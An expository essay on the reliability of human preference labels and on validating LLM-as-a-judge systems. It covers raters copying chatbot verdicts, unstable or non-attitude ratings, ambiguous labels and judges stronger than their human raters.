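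For preference data, a more likely problem is a real person with a verified account who asks a chatbot which answer is better. That person leaves little trace, because the label is a single click and contains no text for a detector to analyze. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a check for multiple-choice labels. They measure whether a worker's labels still correlate with other workers' labels after accounting for the labels a model would give. If a worker only copies the model, no correlation should remain.

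If nobody catches these raters, the evidence becomes circular again. In the earlier correction example, people accepted 72% of the sampled answers, 9 points fewer than the judge, and the corrected estimate was 71%. Suppose a third of the human labels had come from raters who asked the same model and repeated its verdicts. The "human" acceptance rate would be 75%, the correction would shrink to 6 points, and the estimate would rise to 74%. The laboratory would have more confidence in this worse estimate, because the judge's agreement with the raters would rise from 85% to 90% and the standard error would fall from 0.027 to 0.022.

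Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked and four of the 50 who were not for AI use, although the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked less well, since 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A laboratory could also have some of its raters work in person and compare their labels with those collected online.

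### Raters without a settled view

Raters who answer without a chatbot's help may still have no opinion to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls answers given without an opinion non-attitudes, and distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

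The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person had given the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and considered only one a genuine preference that had not yet settled. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions do not show how common each type is in the whole dataset.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, bears more directly on safety because it contains ratings of how harmful different requests are. When the researchers judged two requests to mean the same thing, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out.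 Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

It is less clear whether a laboratory should exclude inconsistent raters. Doing so removes some of the more permissive opinions, which may be sincere. The link between inconsistency and permissiveness may also come partly from the rating scale, because a rater who calls almost everything extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding these raters would improve a reward model.

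Unstable answers are common in ordinary surveys too. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Libby Jenke and Gary King (2026) collected evidence from 59 surveys and found that about 23% of respondents change their answer when asked the identical question twice in one survey. Better wording and stricter filtering of respondents made little difference.

On a yes/no question, a figure like 23% could arise in two ways. Everyone might have a settled view but carelessly give the wrong answer 13% of the time. A perfect judge of their views would then match 87% of single answers, and asking each person several times would reveal those views. Alternatively, 54% of people might have a firm view while the other 46% answer at random. The best possible judge would then match 77% of answers, and asking again would not reveal the views of the other 46%, because they have none.

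A model judge's agreement with human raters means little when the raters have no settled view, because both may be responding to the same cue. Suppose the raters don't care which of two answers they get and pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. A judge that favours long answers will match them. The laboratory will then report that its judge predicts human preferences, although the raters might have chosen differently if the question had been worded differently.

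Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better, and they accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They recommend repeating a small set of questions, some of them reworded. Most preference datasets contain no such repeats, so nobody can tell how stable their labels are. A laboratory that adds repeats can report its judge's agreement separately for the questions that people answer consistently.

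### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

A rater can also have a clear view that the rating form cannot record. If a comment is toxic in one context and harmless in another, a careful rater may consider both labels reasonable, yet most forms require a single choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that requiring a single choice can lead researchers to select the wrong LLM judge.

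Suppose people label 100 comments, of which 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably be labeled either way. On those 40, people give the writer the benefit of the doubt and choose "not toxic". Judge A classifies the 60 clear comments correctly and identifies the other 40 as ambiguous, but labels those "toxic" when it has to pick. Judge B mislabels ten of the clear comments and marks the 40 ambiguous ones "not toxic" without detecting the ambiguity.

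| How people and judges answer | Judge A matches people | Judge B matches people |
|---|---|---|
| They pick one label | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| They tick every reasonable label | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The usual validation would select Judge B. But a company that wants to hold back anything a reasonable reader might find toxic would do much better with Judge A, since Judge B would let all 40 ambiguous comments through.

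Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. The gap may be larger or smaller for other models and other qualities.

More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem. Leaving aside lapses of attention,

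share who choose "toxic" = share who find only "toxic" reasonable + f × share who find both labels reasonable

where f is how often people who find both reasonable pick "toxic". If half the raters choose "toxic", they may be divided into two firm camps, or all of them may find both labels reasonable and pick one at random. The recorded choices would look the same. Statistical correction would only estimate those choices more precisely. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every reasonable option, or adding a "maybe" that means both are reasonable.

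Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each rater the same question again won't reveal this if they apply their own meaning consistently.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that unreliable human labels weaken much of the evidence for model judges. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, which supports the judge only if the ratings measure the intended quality. The paper cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and no shared definitions of the criteria. It also cites evidence that a judge's correlation with human ratings can be artificially high when the raters were very uncertain.

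Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. People rated the fluency of five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Studies that compare model judges with those ratings have given the judges other definitions of fluency and other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Some had the judge rate one summary at a time. One prompt described the lowest grade as "disfluency", which Chehbouni and colleagues point out is a term for a speech disorder. When a judge and the human raters are given different tasks, a low correlation may not mean the judge is inaccurate, and a high one doesn't show that they measured the same thing.

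### Tasks beyond the raters

The best argument for trusting a model judge over people is that it may be more accurate. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT label the topics, stances and other features of 6,183 tweets and news articles. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average, and its labels were more consistent than those of trained annotators. Current models are much stronger, and they can compare an answer with every page of a long contract without getting tired. People can also lack the information to judge, like the τ-bench customers who could not see the database.

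Scoring a strong judge by its agreement with weaker raters can therefore penalise it for being right. Suppose people answer 80% of a set of yes/no factual questions correctly. Judge A is right on 95%, and its errors are independent of theirs. Judge B is right on only 80% and shares half of its errors with people. Counting the questions where both are right or both are wrong, Judge A agrees with people on 77% and Judge B on 80%, so a laboratory selecting for agreement would choose the worse judge. If it instead used Judge A but corrected its scores with the human labels, it would reintroduce the raters' mistakes. Dorner and colleagues also assume that the human labels are correct when they prove a limit on how much human labelling a judge can save.

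This argument depends on having some other way to show that the judge is right. Developers can run a program or look up a clause in a contract. Gilardi and colleagues needed labels they could treat as correct to show that ChatGPT was more accurate. When answers can't be checked directly, a laboratory can give specialists more time and better sources, and have them settle a random sample of questions before they see the judge's verdicts. Without any of these checks, nobody can tell whether a judge that disagrees with people is better than they are or wrong.

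Questions about what people think or want are different, because the claim is about the people themselves. If most users dislike an answer, a model judge that labels it as one they like is wrong, however capable the model is. A model may still predict the majority's view better than one rater does, or predict what someone would say after thinking it over. But researchers can confirm this only by asking more people, or by asking the same person again later.

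Many alignment questions combine a question of fact with a question about what people believe or accept. Whether an assistant misled its users depends on what is true and on what the users came to believe. A model judge may be better than most people at determining what is true, and researchers can check its verdicts against sources. To learn what users came to believe, researchers can ask them after they read the answer. A request for steps that might cause a reactor accident can be divided in the same way. Engineers can say whether the steps would cause an accident, while the public has a say in how much risk an assistant may take in answering. A single harm score combines these judgments, so when a model judge and a human rater disagree, the score doesn't show whether they disagree about what the steps would do or about how much risk is acceptable.
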